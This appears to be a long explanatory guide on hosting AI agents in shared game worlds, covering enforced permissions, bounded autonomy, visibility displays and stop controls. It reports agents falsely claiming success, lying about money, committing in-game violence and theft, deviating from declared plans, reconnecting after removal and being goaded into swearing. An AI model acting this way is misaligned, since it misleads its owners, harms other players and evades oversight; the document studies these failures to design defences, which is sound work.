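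Agents also reported success when they had failed. A researcher asked one agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it wiped its own email program, then announced that the secret was gone. The message was still in the mailbox on the provider's site, and the agent had lost its access to email. A host should therefore check the server's record and never accept an agent's word that it stayed inside a limit or repaired damage.

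In another case, a researcher told two agents to respond to each other's messages. They did so for about an hour, and one set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely. The agents' owner, who had not started the exchange, paid for the computing.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers were looking for single convincing examples, and the set-up was unusually permissive. The agents had unrestricted command lines and ran on OpenClaw, an agent program that comes with advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. The agents could also edit the files containing their operating instructions, so even a well-written rule might not have stayed in place.

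The host of a game server can limit agents more reliably by having the server check permissions for each action than by improving their prompts, though a better prompt might have made the agents more careful about strangers. If a stranger persuades Mason that Ines wants Tom's castle gone, the server still blocks the demolition, because Ines's own permissions don't cover that castle. The host can also set the server to accept changes to Mason's permissions only from an account logged in as the host, regardless of the name shown in chat.

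### Bounded autonomy in a live game

A multiplayer social game by Guo and colleagues at Kotoko AI is the most fully described example of these limits in commercial use. When the team first gave AI characters broad freedom, the characters fixated on narrow ideas, disrupted the room and attempted things the game couldn't carry out. Players ended up either managing every move or giving up control altogether. The team responded with an approach it calls bounded autonomy, which has three interfaces. "Converge" limits how characters respond to each other, "Ground" turns a character's intention into an action the game permits, and "whisper" lets a player influence what a character does next.

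Each character makes a decision every 40 seconds, or sooner if something happens to it. Each time, the server sends the state of the room and recent events to the AI service. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses actions and writes dialogue. The service matches those choices to permitted actions, and the server applies the result and shows it to everyone in the room. Responding to a player takes priority over replying to another character, which takes priority over spontaneous actions.

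The 40-second cycle also limits how often an agent can act spontaneously, though Guo and colleagues present it as a compromise between cost and responsiveness. It suits social gatherings better than combat, where agents must react quickly.

#### When a conversation has to end

Two AI characters can keep answering each other indefinitely, and each reply can draw in others. Converge first decides whom a character answers, preferring the one with whom it has the strongest relationship. It then makes each further reply less likely, using a number *s* that records how deep an event is in a chain. A character's spontaneous action has *s* = 1, a reply to it has *s* = 2, and a reply to that reply has *s* = 3. The chance that a character answers an event at depth *s* is

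P(s) = max(0, 1 − 0.2(s − 1)).

The "max" keeps the chance from falling below zero. For a single chain in which one character may reply at a time, the rule works out as follows.

| Depth *s* | Chance of a reply to this event | Chance that the chain gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | 60% | 80% |
| 4 | 40% | 48% |
| 5 | 20% | 19.2% |
| 6 | 0% | 3.8% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the reply chances before it. For instance, the probability of a chain reaching depth 4 is 1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The average depth is the sum of the column: 1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.48 + 0.192 + 0.038, or about 3.5. No chain can go deeper than 6, because nobody answers an event at that depth.

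Guo and colleagues tested the rule by putting five characters in a party room and starting an interaction between two of them. In 20 trials with the rule, every chain ended by itself, at a mean depth of 4.4 and a maximum of 6. In 20 trials without it, every chain reached the safety cap of 10. The mean is higher than 3.5 probably because several characters could answer the same event, which gave the chain more chances to continue. When they repeated the test with other pairs of characters and a friendlier opening, the chains again ended by themselves with the rule and reached the cap without it.

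The rule sets the chance of a seventh step to zero, so a chain of ten is impossible, and the trials mainly confirm that the software works as written. The more informative result is that characters had more room for spontaneous behaviour, which rose from 61.5% of events to an average of 77.3%. The team didn't compare the rule with a fixed cut-off or with a prompt asking characters to wind up their conversations. A fixed cut-off would also have prevented endless chains, but it would have stopped every long conversation at the same point.

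#### Matching an intention to a permitted action

The game's action set has 378 "behaviour bundles", each combining elements such as an animation, movement, dialogue and a change in a relationship. Of these, 258 involve talking to another character, 90 are wordless gestures towards another character, and 30 are things a character does alone.

The model's wording often doesn't match a bundle's name exactly, so Ground looks for the closest one. An encoder, a small model separate from the one that writes the dialogue, turns each phrase into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software compares these lists using cosine similarity, a score that approaches 1 for phrases with very similar meanings. The intention "read a book quietly" matched the bundle "Read a book" with a score of 0.634. The closest bundle to "teleport to a different dimension" was "Jump", which scored 0.248. That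 was below the threshold of 0.3, so the system carried out a safe default action instead.

Before matching, the software also removes bundles that contradict the character's mood, so a happy character can't pick an angry action.

The researchers wrote 100 test intentions, and one person judged whether each match was reasonable.

| Type of action | Reasonable matches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to another character | 39 of 45 | 87% |
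| Acting alone | 21 of 25 | 84% |
| Gestures without talk | 19 of 30 | 63% |

Even the first figure looks slightly too high, because the judge accepted a bundle for expressing disagreement as a match for an intention to express agreement. Counting that as a mistake would lower the accuracy to 84%.

The percentage understates how serious the gesture errors are. The system matched a warm smile and a pat on the shoulder to intimate gestures, and "take a photo with them" to a sexually explicit action. The photo match scored 0.636, slightly higher than the correct match for reading a book, so a threshold high enough to reject it would also have rejected the correct one. The safe default also caught only one of the four impossible actions that characters tried alone. The other three, including flying, scored high enough for the system to carry out an unrelated action.

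Guo and colleagues then removed the 20 most explicit gestures, expecting the matching to improve, but accuracy fell from 63% to 53%. Some of the removed gestures had been reasonable matches for forceful intentions such as pushing someone away, and the system replaced them with less relevant intimate gestures. The filter was still useful because it made the most explicit actions impossible, but it couldn't ensure that the system chose appropriately from the remaining gestures.

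An action set limits a character to the actions on a list, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen action will suit the moment. Designers should assume that any action may appear at the worst possible time. If it would be unacceptable for a stranger's character to touch another player's character on the neck, that gesture should require the other player's agreement, however rarely the system is likely to choose it.

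#### Whisper

A player can type a short phrase to a character to influence its next move. The phrase guides what the character does and says but isn't a command, so the character can express it in its own way. If a player types "compliment their recent achievement", the character might smile and praise a colleague's sales pitch.

The character followed the intended direction at least partly in 26 of 30 test cases. Five of these were partial successes in which, for example, the words fitted but the gesture didn't. All 20 whispers about dealing with another character worked at least partly, compared with 6 of 10 about something the character should do alone. The list of solo actions is short, and there is no spoken dialogue to compensate for a poor match. When the researchers replaced five whispers with their opposites and kept everything else the same, the characters changed direction each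 time.

Whisper gives a character a strong hint, which works well when the character's surprises are part of the fun but is too weak when a player wants the character to leave somebody alone. The player whom the character approaches also has no way to refuse.

The evidence for the whole system comes from the company that built it. The researchers knew the list of actions when they wrote the test intentions and did not use real players' whispers, so accuracy may be lower in the live game. One person scored the whisper cases. The team interviewed only two players, to understand what they wanted rather than to test the controls. One of them felt the character was "inauthentic" when it said things the player wouldn't have said, a problem that limiting its actions would not fix.

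### What happened when a rule was only written down

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) came close to comparing written rules with enforced ones. They built a simulated town with more than 40 locations and ran five copies of it for 15 days, with no human players. Each copy had ten agents, whose roles and starting conditions were the same in every copy. The agents had more than 120 tools, meaning actions that the software could carry out for them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran all the agents in one town, Grok 4.1 Fast in the second, Gemini 3 Flash in the third and GPT-5-mini in the fourth. The fifth town had a mixture of all four models.

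The software enforced many of the town's rules. Agents had to be at the town hall to vote, at the library to use research tools and at the police station to file a complaint. They could accept an invitation only if one existed, and could take part in some shared activities only after a partner had agreed. If an agent didn't meet a condition, the software blocked the action, whatever the agent claimed.

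The researchers banned violence, theft and arson only in the prompt and the tool descriptions. They deliberately left the tools for punching, stealing and burning down buildings working, to see which agents would use them.

| Town | Violations as a share of actions | Agents left after 15 days | Confirmed lies about having no money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0% | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini | 5.3% | 10 | 3 |
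| Grok | 4.6% | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.04% to 4.2%, depending on the model | 3 | 7 |

In the Grok town, agents were punching each other and stealing within 90 minutes, and all ten were gone within four days. Agents in the Gemini town committed crimes throughout the experiment. In the mixed town, two agents running on Gemini committed 216 of the 237 violations, such as punches, thefts and arson.

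Punching shows the difference between the two kinds of rule most clearly. A written rule made it illegal, while the software allowed it only when the attacker was near the victim. Many agents broke the written rule, but none could punch someone on the other side of town.

The Claude town is the best evidence for prompts, because its agents committed none of the banned acts in 15 days. But a host usually can't choose which model an agent owner uses. The other agents in a town may also affect how a model behaves. In the mixed town, another agent repeatedly burned a Claude agent's home, and the Claude agent then threatened it and stole from it twice. A Claude agent in the same role did neither in the all-Claude town.

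Claude's agents also told the most confirmed lies about money. Typically, an agent asked several others for help, claiming to have no credits left when the records showed that it did. No location check could have prevented this. In the mixed town, the software refused an agent's transfer for lack of funds but did not stop the agent from announcing, two seconds later, that it had sent the payment.

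These results are weaker evidence of which model is safest than the table might suggest. The figures come from one representative run per town, the models were cheap versions rather than the strongest available, and newer ones have since replaced several of them. The prompt also told agents that they could gain influence by asserting dominance through punches and intimidation, then added that physical violence was criminal. One role called for physical confrontations. A plain ban without those incentives might have worked better.

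Agents in real worlds face mixed incentives too. An owner may tell an agent to get rich as fast as possible and also to respect other players. A host who depends on the second instruction is relying on the model to favour the players every time the two conflict.

### A permission table for a building server

To apply these limits, a host needs to decide how to handle each request Mason might make. *Agentao* (2026), which describes control software for agents in general, sorts requests into three groups: allow, ask a person, or deny. It checks absolute prohibitions before ordinary rules, so a broad permission can't override a prohibition. MineAgent, an assistant for Minecraft, already uses the middle option by asking the player to approve actions that shouldn't run automatically.

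The table below is an invented example for Mason, and the numbers are only starting points. As with consent, an unanswered question counts as a refusal. The "ask first" column should stay short, because every question interrupts somebody.

| Limit | Allow | Ask first | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action set | Walk, place and break ordinary blocks, chat, trade bricks | Open a chest: its owner | Fire, lava, flowing water, explosives, server commands |
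| Area | Build and break on Ines's plot; walk on public paths | Change a neighbour's plot: that neighbour | Change public buildings or unclaimed land |
| Rate | 10 blocks broken and 2 messages a minute, shared by all of Ines's agents | Break more than 300 blocks in a day: Ines | Anything over the per-minute limits |
| Spending | Up to 20 coins a day | From 21 to 100 coins a day: Ines | More than 100 coins a day, or any real money |
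| Audience | Answer a nearby player who speaks to it | Start a conversation: the other player | Messages to the whole server or to anyone who has blocked it |
| Memory | Ines's building plans and Mason's own actions | Store another player's words: that player | Private messages between other people |
| Instructions | Tasks from Ines within these limits; a request from anyone to leave them alone | Tasks from other players: Ines | Changes to this table by anyone except the host |

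The memory row is the hardest to enforce. The server can refuse to deliver private messages to Mason, but once Tom has spoken to Mason, the host has to trust Ines not to store Tom's words without asking. The server can mostly enforce the other rows if it handles chests, trades and private messages itself. The instructions row needs some care because the server can't detect whose idea an action was. It can still check each action against the rows above and give Tom a command that stops Mason from contacting him, separate from the stop controls that halt an agent altogether.

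Suppose Mason reaches the castle on its way to build the road and asks to break a block in the east wall. Breaking an ordinary block isn't one of the absolute prohibitions, and Mason is within its rate limit. The server looks up the block's position, finds that it is on Tom's plot and sends him a permission request. Tom is asleep, so the request expires and the block stays in place.

The server should also tell Mason why it refused. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor for agents in general that returns structured feedback whenever it blocks an action. With only a bare error message, Mason might try each block of the wall in turn. If the server replies that the whole plot belongs to Tom and that he hasn't agreed, Mason can plan a road around the castle. If Mason keeps trying anyway, the server can refuse every request and stop passing the questions on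 to Tom.

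## Showing players an agent's limits and actions

Suppose the permission table works, and the server refuses every attempt Mason makes to break Tom's wall. Tom logs in and finds Mason swinging a pickaxe at the wall without effect. He can't tell whether the server is blocking Mason, the connection is slow or the wall is about to collapse. Because he doesn't know where Mason may dig, he can't predict where it will go next. If he finds a hole beside his gate, he won't know whether it is a violation he should report.

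Players can easily mistake a limit they can't see for a fault. In the game that Guo and colleagues describe, a player who told their character to teleport and saw it do something else would probably conclude that the software was broken.

*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sets a better standard for AI narrators of interactive stories. A narrator may block or redirect what a player tries to do, but must acknowledge the attempt and explain the result. A host could apply this to agents by having the server show a small padlock on the wall, with the words "Not Mason's plot", whenever it refuses an action by Mason.

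### What to show and where

Players need to know six facts about an agent. Each can appear in the game world, for people nearby, and in the interface, for people who are elsewhere or can't see the in-world display.

| Fact | In the world | In the interface |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Tool icons on a card that opens when a player inspects the agent | A plain list: "Can place and break blocks. Can't use fire." |
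| Working area | A coloured line on the ground | A shaded area on the map |
| Current task | A short status above the avatar, such as "Clearing a road" | The same phrase in the list of players |
| Next planned action | An outline around the next block it will break | A notice to the owner of that plot |
| Whose instruction it follows | The owner's badge on the avatar | "Working for Ines", with a button to message her |
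| Whether it is recording | A lantern on the avatar that lights up when the agent receives chat | An icon in the chat window |

The best evidence for drawing areas and paths on the ground comes from research on robots. *Seeing Thru Walls* (2021) summarises several experiments. In one, people understood where a robot was going better and felt more comfortable with arrows on the floor than with no indication. In another, people made fewer errors with a projector than with a text description or a monitor. *Projecting Robot Navigation Paths* (2021) adds that a whole crowd can see a projection without special equipment. This kind of shared display is even easier in a game, because every player's client can draw the path.

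A coloured line doesn't help a blind player, so the client should also provide the same information as text or data. Syed and colleagues warn that an assistant agent given only the picture must interpret it with a vision model, and the user may then act on the model's mistakes. Sighted players also need to know what the colours mean. In *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction*, Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe (2021) argue that pedestrians may not fully understand a self-driving car's signals until somebody explains them.

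The server should generate the display of permitted actions and working area from the rules it enforces, so that the two always match. The task and next action come from Mason's software, so they are only claims. Recording is harder to show accurately because the server can't see what Ines's computer stores. An unlit lantern should therefore mean that Mason can't hear players, not that it isn't saving what they say.

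### Displays as a target for regulation

Marketing emails in several countries must include an unsubscribe button. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, argue that regulators could impose similar requirements on agents. They examined 22 publicly available systems, including Claude Code, Cursor, ChatGPT agent and several research assistants, but no games or other shared worlds. Three researchers collected screenshots, grouped similar elements and arrived at six design patterns:

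- The interface shows the agent's reasoning, plans and actions step by step.
- The user can interrupt the agent or take over.
- A "watch mode" requires the user's supervision around sensitive information, such as a bank page, and limits what the agent captures.
- The user can write rules, for example about when the agent must ask for approval.
- The user can inspect and edit the agent's memory.
- The interface shows that the agent is working in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer, and whether that sandbox is still intact.

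Feng, Kim and colleagues consider all six suitable for regulation, partly because a developer might otherwise remove a useful control for convenience. They would start with the condition of the sandbox. Many developers already show an agent's reasoning because it makes the product easier to use, but few show whether anything has leaked out of the sandbox.

On a building server, the closest equivalent is a sign showing that the permission check still works. The server could have a test account attempt a forbidden action every hour, then display "Boundary last tested 20 minutes ago". The test would have to cover the ways agents actually get past boundaries, or the sign would reassure people without showing that the boundary holds. Feng, Kim and colleagues give a similar warning about poor measures of a sandbox's health.

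Their study analyses interfaces and doesn't test what users do with them. It shows that developers can build these displays, but not that the displays will help people spot a dangerous plan or stop an agent sooner. The researchers acknowledge that somebody in watch mode may not be paying attention, and recommend testing any regulation for unintended effects. The patterns mainly help the agent's user. Ines would get the plan, the interrupt button and the memory editor, while Tom, whose wall is at risk, might see none of them.

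### What people do with more information

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) first asked 48 people to watch a person and an automated helper play Minecraft. They saw either no explanation of the helper's behaviour, a short status phrase or a diagram of its decision rules. The researchers interrupted every two minutes to ask questions. Both the phrase and the diagram improved people's understanding of the helper's decisions, but only the diagram significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next.

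In a second experiment, 30 people built a house while the helper gathered materials. The 13 less skilled players finished faster with the status phrase than with no explanation, but the diagram didn't speed them up. The 17 more skilled players took longer with an explanation. But participants overall rated the helper with the diagram as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one with no explanation. A host therefore can't rely on players' ratings to tell whether a display helps them work faster.

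Extra information can help experienced players too. In a question-answering game described in *What can AI do for me* (2018), experts gained more than novices from seeing several explanations together, possibly because the explanations helped them answer the question, whereas the Minecraft diagram distracted skilled players from building. Tom isn't working with Mason and mainly wants to know whether his wall is safe, so a short status with details on a card is a sensible default for him.

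Even short messages become a problem when many agents display them at once. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026, *Are eHMIs always helpful?*) had 45 people cross a virtual four-lane street in front of self-driving cars. When several cars were present, their displays increased people's mental load, distracted them and sometimes misled them, mainly when a car in another lane signalled that it was giving way. Messages about the car, such as "Braking", were more distracting, while messages telling the pedestrian what to do, such as "Walk", led to more misjudgements when the cars behaved differently.

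The participants were all in their twenties, and most worked in or studied transport. Misreading a builder is also less dangerous than misreading a car. But the same problem could arise in a crowded square, where "Safe to pass" above Mason wouldn't cover the agent beside it, so "Digging here" would be better. When twenty agents are nearby, the client should show details only for those approaching the player or the player's property.

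### Plans that differ from actions

A displayed plan can mislead people because agents often don't follow their plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents write a plan, then act one step at a time with the plan in view. An agent passed if it carried out every step the researchers could check, in the declared order, even if it did other things in between. The pass rate ranged from 12% for one model on coding tasks to 68% for another on websites. Agents followed longer plans less often. On simulated household tasks, the model Qwen3.6 followed 36.5% of plans with four or five steps, but only 9.5% of those with six or seven.

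None of these tasks took place in a shared world. An agent may have a good reason to change its plan, such as a locked door, but a neighbour who relied on the plan is still misled.

People also miss problems in plans that look sensible. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of AI assistants for everyday tasks, some participants didn't notice that the agent's chosen itinerary conflicted with the task's requirements. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, suggests that refining a plan can increase people's trust in it without helping them judge it more accurately.

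*The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* explains that overtrust can lead pedestrians to rely on a self-driving car's sign and pay too little attention to how the car is moving. Tom could make the same mistake if Mason's status were "Resting" while its pickaxe was moving.

The host can prevent some of these mismatches by tying the display to the action. Mason would declare the next ten blocks it wants to break, and the server would outline them and stop it from breaking any others for the next minute. Oota and colleagues similarly replaced the general-purpose control loop with software that enforced the plan's structure. The success rate on household tasks rose from 48% to 92%, so holding an agent to its plan needn't make it less useful. Declaring actions in advance would suit building better than combat or conversation, where the delay would ruin the exchange.

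### What users of AI companions don't see

In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) examined agents that remember their users, wake on a timer and start conversations. In their first study, they read the code, prompts and documentation of 12 open-source projects but did not run the software. Four projects were companions, four were assistants, one was presented as both, and three were reusable components. In the second study, they interviewed ten women aged 19 to 37 who had built or modified their own companions, nine of whom described the agent as a romantic partner.

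The code contained several operations that users might never see. The companion Miru stores the model's impressions of the user, which may be wrong. If the user turns down its attempts at contact, Miru records the refusal as part of their relationship, and the researchers found no code that shows the user this note. The assistant Sentient revises records about the user while the user is away. Another assistant, Leon, keeps records for a time after marking them as deleted.

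Users also can't tell from a conversation whether a limit is enforced by code. Miru's code checks whether the user has recently been active before delivering a message. Another assistant, GAIA, relies on a prompt instruction not to repeat offers the user has declined. Feng, Xiao and Shen recommend showing which behaviours the code enforces, which depend on instructions and which are defaults. Mason's card could do the same: "Can't dig outside this plot (enforced). Asked to be polite (instruction only)."

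Some of the women chose not to look at everything their companions did. One connected an email tool so that her agent could write to pen pals without her reading the letters, which she considered part of its own life. Another rarely interfered with her agent's diaries but stepped in when it revealed her occupation in a forum post.

From these accounts, Feng, Xiao and Shen derive a principle they call protective visibility. Users should always be able to inspect and correct an agent's records about them and its actions with consequences outside the relationship, such as public posts, purchases and messages to other people, but they needn't read everything the agent writes for itself. This is a sensible compromise, but the accounts come from ten people from one social media platform, nearly all in romantic relationships with their agents, so they can't establish how other users feel about privacy.

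### Protective visibility for bystanders

In a shared world, much of what an agent writes for itself is about other people. If Ines's agent, Mason, writes in its diary that Tom seemed drunk again, Tom should be able to inspect and correct that entry, whatever Ines prefers. She may be happy to leave the diary unread, but Tom isn't Mason's user and has no reason to respect its privacy.

There is a similar gap in the pen pals' case. They received the messages, but under protective visibility the right to inspect belongs to the woman who connected the email tool, and she had chosen not to read them. A host should show an agent's actions to the people they affect rather than rely on an owner who may not look.

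Some records concern more than one person. An entry about an argument between Tom and Ines might include something she told the agent, Mason, in confidence. Tom should see the part about himself, and a moderator should settle disputes about the rest. The host would have to make access to these records a condition of entry for an agent like Mason, and trust Ines to comply.

### Limits that people can exploit

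Visible limits can also help people take advantage of an agent. If everyone can see that Mason may spend 20 coins without asking, a trader can charge it exactly 20 for a loaf of bread. Someone who knows its whole route can keep putting blocks in its way. A label showing that Ines last answered three hours ago helps Tom, but a vandal can also use it to guess that she probably isn't watching.

Hiding the rules doesn't offer much protection, because people can discover them by trying things. In the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, simulated players couldn't see the hidden facts or plot rules, but they still tried to skip ahead and test what the story allowed. The best narrator, GPT-5.2, got through 20 turns without a detected conflict in only 42% of runs. The benchmark didn't test players who could see the rules, so it doesn't show whether seeing them would have led to more conflicts.

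A host should show the limits that protect other people, since the server enforces them whether or not anyone knows about them. The host can keep exact budgets and remaining allowances private. The label could also show "Owner away, contact the host" instead of the time of Ines's last answer. This still reveals that she is away, but Tom needs to know whom to contact.

### Who should see what

| Audience | Facts |
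|---|---|
| Everyone | Permitted actions in plain words, working area, current task, next action, owner's account name, whether the agent receives chat |
| The person affected | Requests and refusals involving their property, and records about them |
| The owner | The full plan, the model's reasoning, remaining budget, every refusal and the agent's memory |
| Moderators only | The thresholds that trigger an alert, the owner's private contact details and the names of people who report the agent |

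Showing the full plan only to the owner fits what people who built agent prototypes said in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025). They thought end users might want to see only the names of actions, though they wanted more detail themselves. They also found an agent's reasoning more useful after a task than during it. But they were guessing what end users would want, so a host should test the displays with ordinary players.

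Even the owner shouldn't see who reported the agent. If Tom reports Mason for digging under his gate and Ines learns it was him, he may be more reluctant to report the next breach.

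## Pausing, removing and shutting down an agent

Suppose Tom reports Mason for digging under his gate while Ines is asleep, and the moderator on duty finds that the server's boundary check has failed. The moderator needs a stop control, which is any means of halting an agent from outside. These controls range from the weakest, which only hides Mason's chat, to the strongest, which returns the server to its state of an hour ago and could also undo whatever other players have built since.

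### Eight stop controls, from weakest to strongest

| Control | Who should hold it | What continues afterwards | How people could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mute: hide the agent's messages | Each player, for their own screen; moderators, for everyone | Movement, digging and trading | A group files false reports until a moderator silences a rival's shop assistant |
| Freeze: refuse all its actions for a few minutes | Moderators and the owner | The agent's software, its owner's bill for the model, and any fire or water already spreading | A thief freezes a guard agent and robs the shop |
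| Cancel: discard the current action and everything queued behind it | Moderators and the owner | The agent itself, which may choose the same task again | Somebody cancels every job so that the agent never finishes one |
| Remove: send it out of an area | The host; landowners, for their own plots | Its activity next door | A landowner takes payment from an agent, then ejects it before handing over the goods |
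| Revoke credentials: end its login and refuse new ones | The host, for one server; the world operator, for the whole world | The software on the owner's machine | A false report locks a competitor out just before an auction |
| End the process: shut down the agent's software | The owner, or the studio if it runs the agent | Any separate program that the agent started | Somebody who steals the owner's password can switch the agent off |
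| Disable the model: stop it from answering | The model provider | Code the model has already written, and agents on other models | A player provokes one character into a violation to get a studio's whole cast cut off |
| Roll back: restore the world to its state before the agent's actions | The host, with a second moderator's agreement | Messages people have read, and copies outside the world | A player buys from the agent, hides the goods, then asks for a rollback to recover the coins |

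The moderator should usually freeze Mason first. The server then refuses every request from Mason's account, so the freeze works even if leftover code keeps sending requests. If the report was false, the moderator can lift the freeze and nothing is lost. But Mason would resume digging once unfrozen, so a moderator who confirms the problem should also cancel the task.

Removing Mason may achieve very little. On the night it tore down Tom's wall, its software reconnected ten seconds after the host ejected it. The host has to revoke Mason's credentials and also refuse new logins from Ines's other agents, or she could return with one under another name. Even then, the host can't end the process on her computer. On a public server, a kill switch, which ends an agent's operation and keeps it from restarting, therefore requires Ines's cooperation, unless the model provider cuts her off.

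Credentials can also expire. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends giving agents time-limited credentials so that the agents don't run forever. Mason's login might last 15 minutes and renew only if Ines answers a prompt. If she last answered at 11:00 and then went to bed, Mason would lose access by 11:15, without anyone having to notice a problem.

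Disabling a model is a blunt measure because many people may depend on it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. A game whose characters ran on one of these models would have lost them all during the suspension, for reasons unrelated to the game.

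A rollback comes last because it can harm people who had nothing to do with the agent. It also doesn't stop the agent, so the host must halt it first. Suppose Mason knocks a hole in the wall at ten o'clock and a visitor puts a bench in the gap at half past. Restoring the whole server to ten o'clock would delete the bench and half an hour of everybody's work. Restoring only the blocks Mason broke would leave one conflict, over the bench, which Tom and the visitor can settle.

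#### A button for every player

Tom should be able to immediately stop Mason from acting on him or his property, without giving a reason. Stopping Mason for everyone is a larger power, and a player could use it to sabotage Ines's road. If a host let each player freeze any agent for two minutes once an hour, thirty players working together could keep Mason frozen all day. After one player has frozen an agent, any further freeze within the hour should therefore need a moderator.

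### How much an agent can do before it stops

The speed of the stop button often matters less than one would expect, because most of the delay can come before anyone presses it. Suppose, for illustration, that eight agents each place or break four blocks a second. Somebody notices the damage after 20 seconds, a moderator takes another 10 seconds to decide, and the stop takes effect 1 second later.

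edits = agents × edits per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to decide + seconds to stop)

= 8 × 4 × (20 + 10 + 1) = 992

| Change to the example | Total time | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 seconds | 992 |
| The stop takes half a second | 30.5 seconds | 976 |
| Somebody notices after 10 seconds | 21 seconds | 672 |
| The stop waits for a 40-second decision cycle | 70 seconds | 2,240 |
| Each agent may make one edit every two seconds | 31 seconds | 124 |

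Noticing twice as fast prevents 320 edits, compared with 16 for making the button twice as fast. But the button becomes the main problem if it sends a message that the agent's software reads only before the next decision. With the 40-second cycle in Guo and colleagues' game, the agents could continue for up to 40 seconds after the moderator pressed the button.

The rate limit helps most because it cuts the damage by seven-eighths, no matter how slowly people react. With the limit in place, even a stop delayed by 40 seconds would let through only 280 edits. A host should therefore set the rate limit before the agents arrive and have the server enforce the stop. Any remaining effort should go into noticing trouble sooner.

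Twenty seconds is also optimistic for a small server at night. If nobody noticed for 20 minutes, the agents would make 38,752 edits without the limit and 4,844 with it. If the server instead froze them automatically at the 200th edit, with the same one-second delay, they would make 232. But this would also interrupt agents building a legitimate road after 200 blocks, so an automatic trigger should count edits that change other people's property or undo recent work, and it should do no more than freeze the agents.

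### A stop drill

A host can't tell from the settings page whether a moderator will find the right button at two in the morning. A drill tests the people and the software together:

1. **Build a test area.** Put up a wall that nobody cares about, beside a small structure belonging to a volunteer. Record the position of every block.
2. **Send in eight test agents.** Give two of them orders to dismantle the wall at the normal rate limit, and have the other six do harmless work nearby. Leave one program running that keeps sending requests after its agent stops.
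3. **Don't warn the moderators.** They may know that drills happen, but not when. Start the clock at the first block removed.
4. **Take away the easy solutions.** Tell the agents' owner not to answer, and in some drills block the connection to the model provider.
5. **Let an agent try to come back.** Have its software reconnect every ten seconds for ten minutes.
6. **Roll back the damage.** Compare every block with the record from the first step.

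The pass marks below are starting points for a building server. A host should set them before the drill, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the result.

| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Time until somebody notices | 20 seconds |
| Time until a moderator decides | 10 seconds |
| Time until the last edit after the button | 1 second |
| Edits in the next ten minutes, including from leftover code | None |
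| Successful reconnections | None |
| Harmless agents working again | All six within 2 minutes |
| Wall blocks restored | All |
| Changes to the volunteer's structure | None |

The host should run a separate drill with a false report, in which a player claims that a harmless agent is wrecking a house. The moderator passes if they do no more than freeze the agent briefly. Without this drill, moderators could score well by banning every agent that someone reports.

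A few successful drills are weak evidence that a stop control is reliable. A control that fails one time in ten will still pass 20 drills in a row about 12% of the time. The host should repeat the drill after each change to the server, the moderators' tools or the agents' software, because any of these changes can break a control that used to work.

### Knowing which agent to stop

A moderator with eight controls still has to choose the right agent to use them on. Companies have a similar problem with agents on their own computers, and some now buy stop controls for them. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, launched the AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. It cuts off a running agent, blocks it from starting again on chosen machines and removes its access to the company network. An authorised administrator has to trigger it, and the software records each use. At launch it could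 stop an agent only at a gateway, a checkpoint that the agent's traffic passes through. CrowdStrike promised that it would soon also be able to stop an agent on the machine where it runs.

Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, compares the product to a car's brake, since the driver still has to judge when to press it. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, he argues that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time", and proving afterwards what the agent did. Mitiga also sells security services, so he isn't neutral, but the exposure calculation supports him, because noticing and deciding took 30 of the 31 seconds.

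In an announcement, CrowdStrike (2026) describes the hardest case as an agent that breaks no rules but has been manipulated or has drifted from its purpose. Tools that check policies and logs find no violation and can't tell the agent from the person running it. CrowdStrike plans to release a detector by the end of 2026 that learns how each agent and its owner normally behave and flags departures. The announcement gives no error rates, and an agent will also behave unusually when its owner gives it a new project.

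A reversible stop is more useful the less a moderator knows. For example, a moderator on a game server may see a wall coming down with three agents beside it, one of them repairing the damage. It would be sensible to freeze all three, then check which account removed the blocks. Two innocent agents would lose about a minute, which matters much less than losing the wall. If the moderator could only ban agents permanently, it would be fairer to wait until the culprit was certain, but the wall would fall in the meantime.

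This is also a reason to give every agent an identity separate from its owner's, as Sherlock recommends. If Ines uses the same account to play and to run Mason, freezing that account to stop Mason locks her out as well.

Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, thinks a universal kill switch is close to impossible because people use so many models and agents. He tells companies to control their own agents and defend against everyone else's. A game host is in much the same position.

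### Correcting a character instead of shutting it down

Epic Games had to deal with a misbehaving character in front of a very large audience. On the day in May 2025 when it put the AI-driven Darth Vader into Fortnite, players got him to swear, and clips spread quickly. Epic said it had issued a hotfix, a small change to the live game, within 30 minutes of the incident. It changed what Vader could be led to say and left him in the game, where players could continue to recruit him and talk to him. Epic didn't publish the details of the fix. (The dispute over the actor's voice was a separate matter, and the hotfix did nothing about it.)

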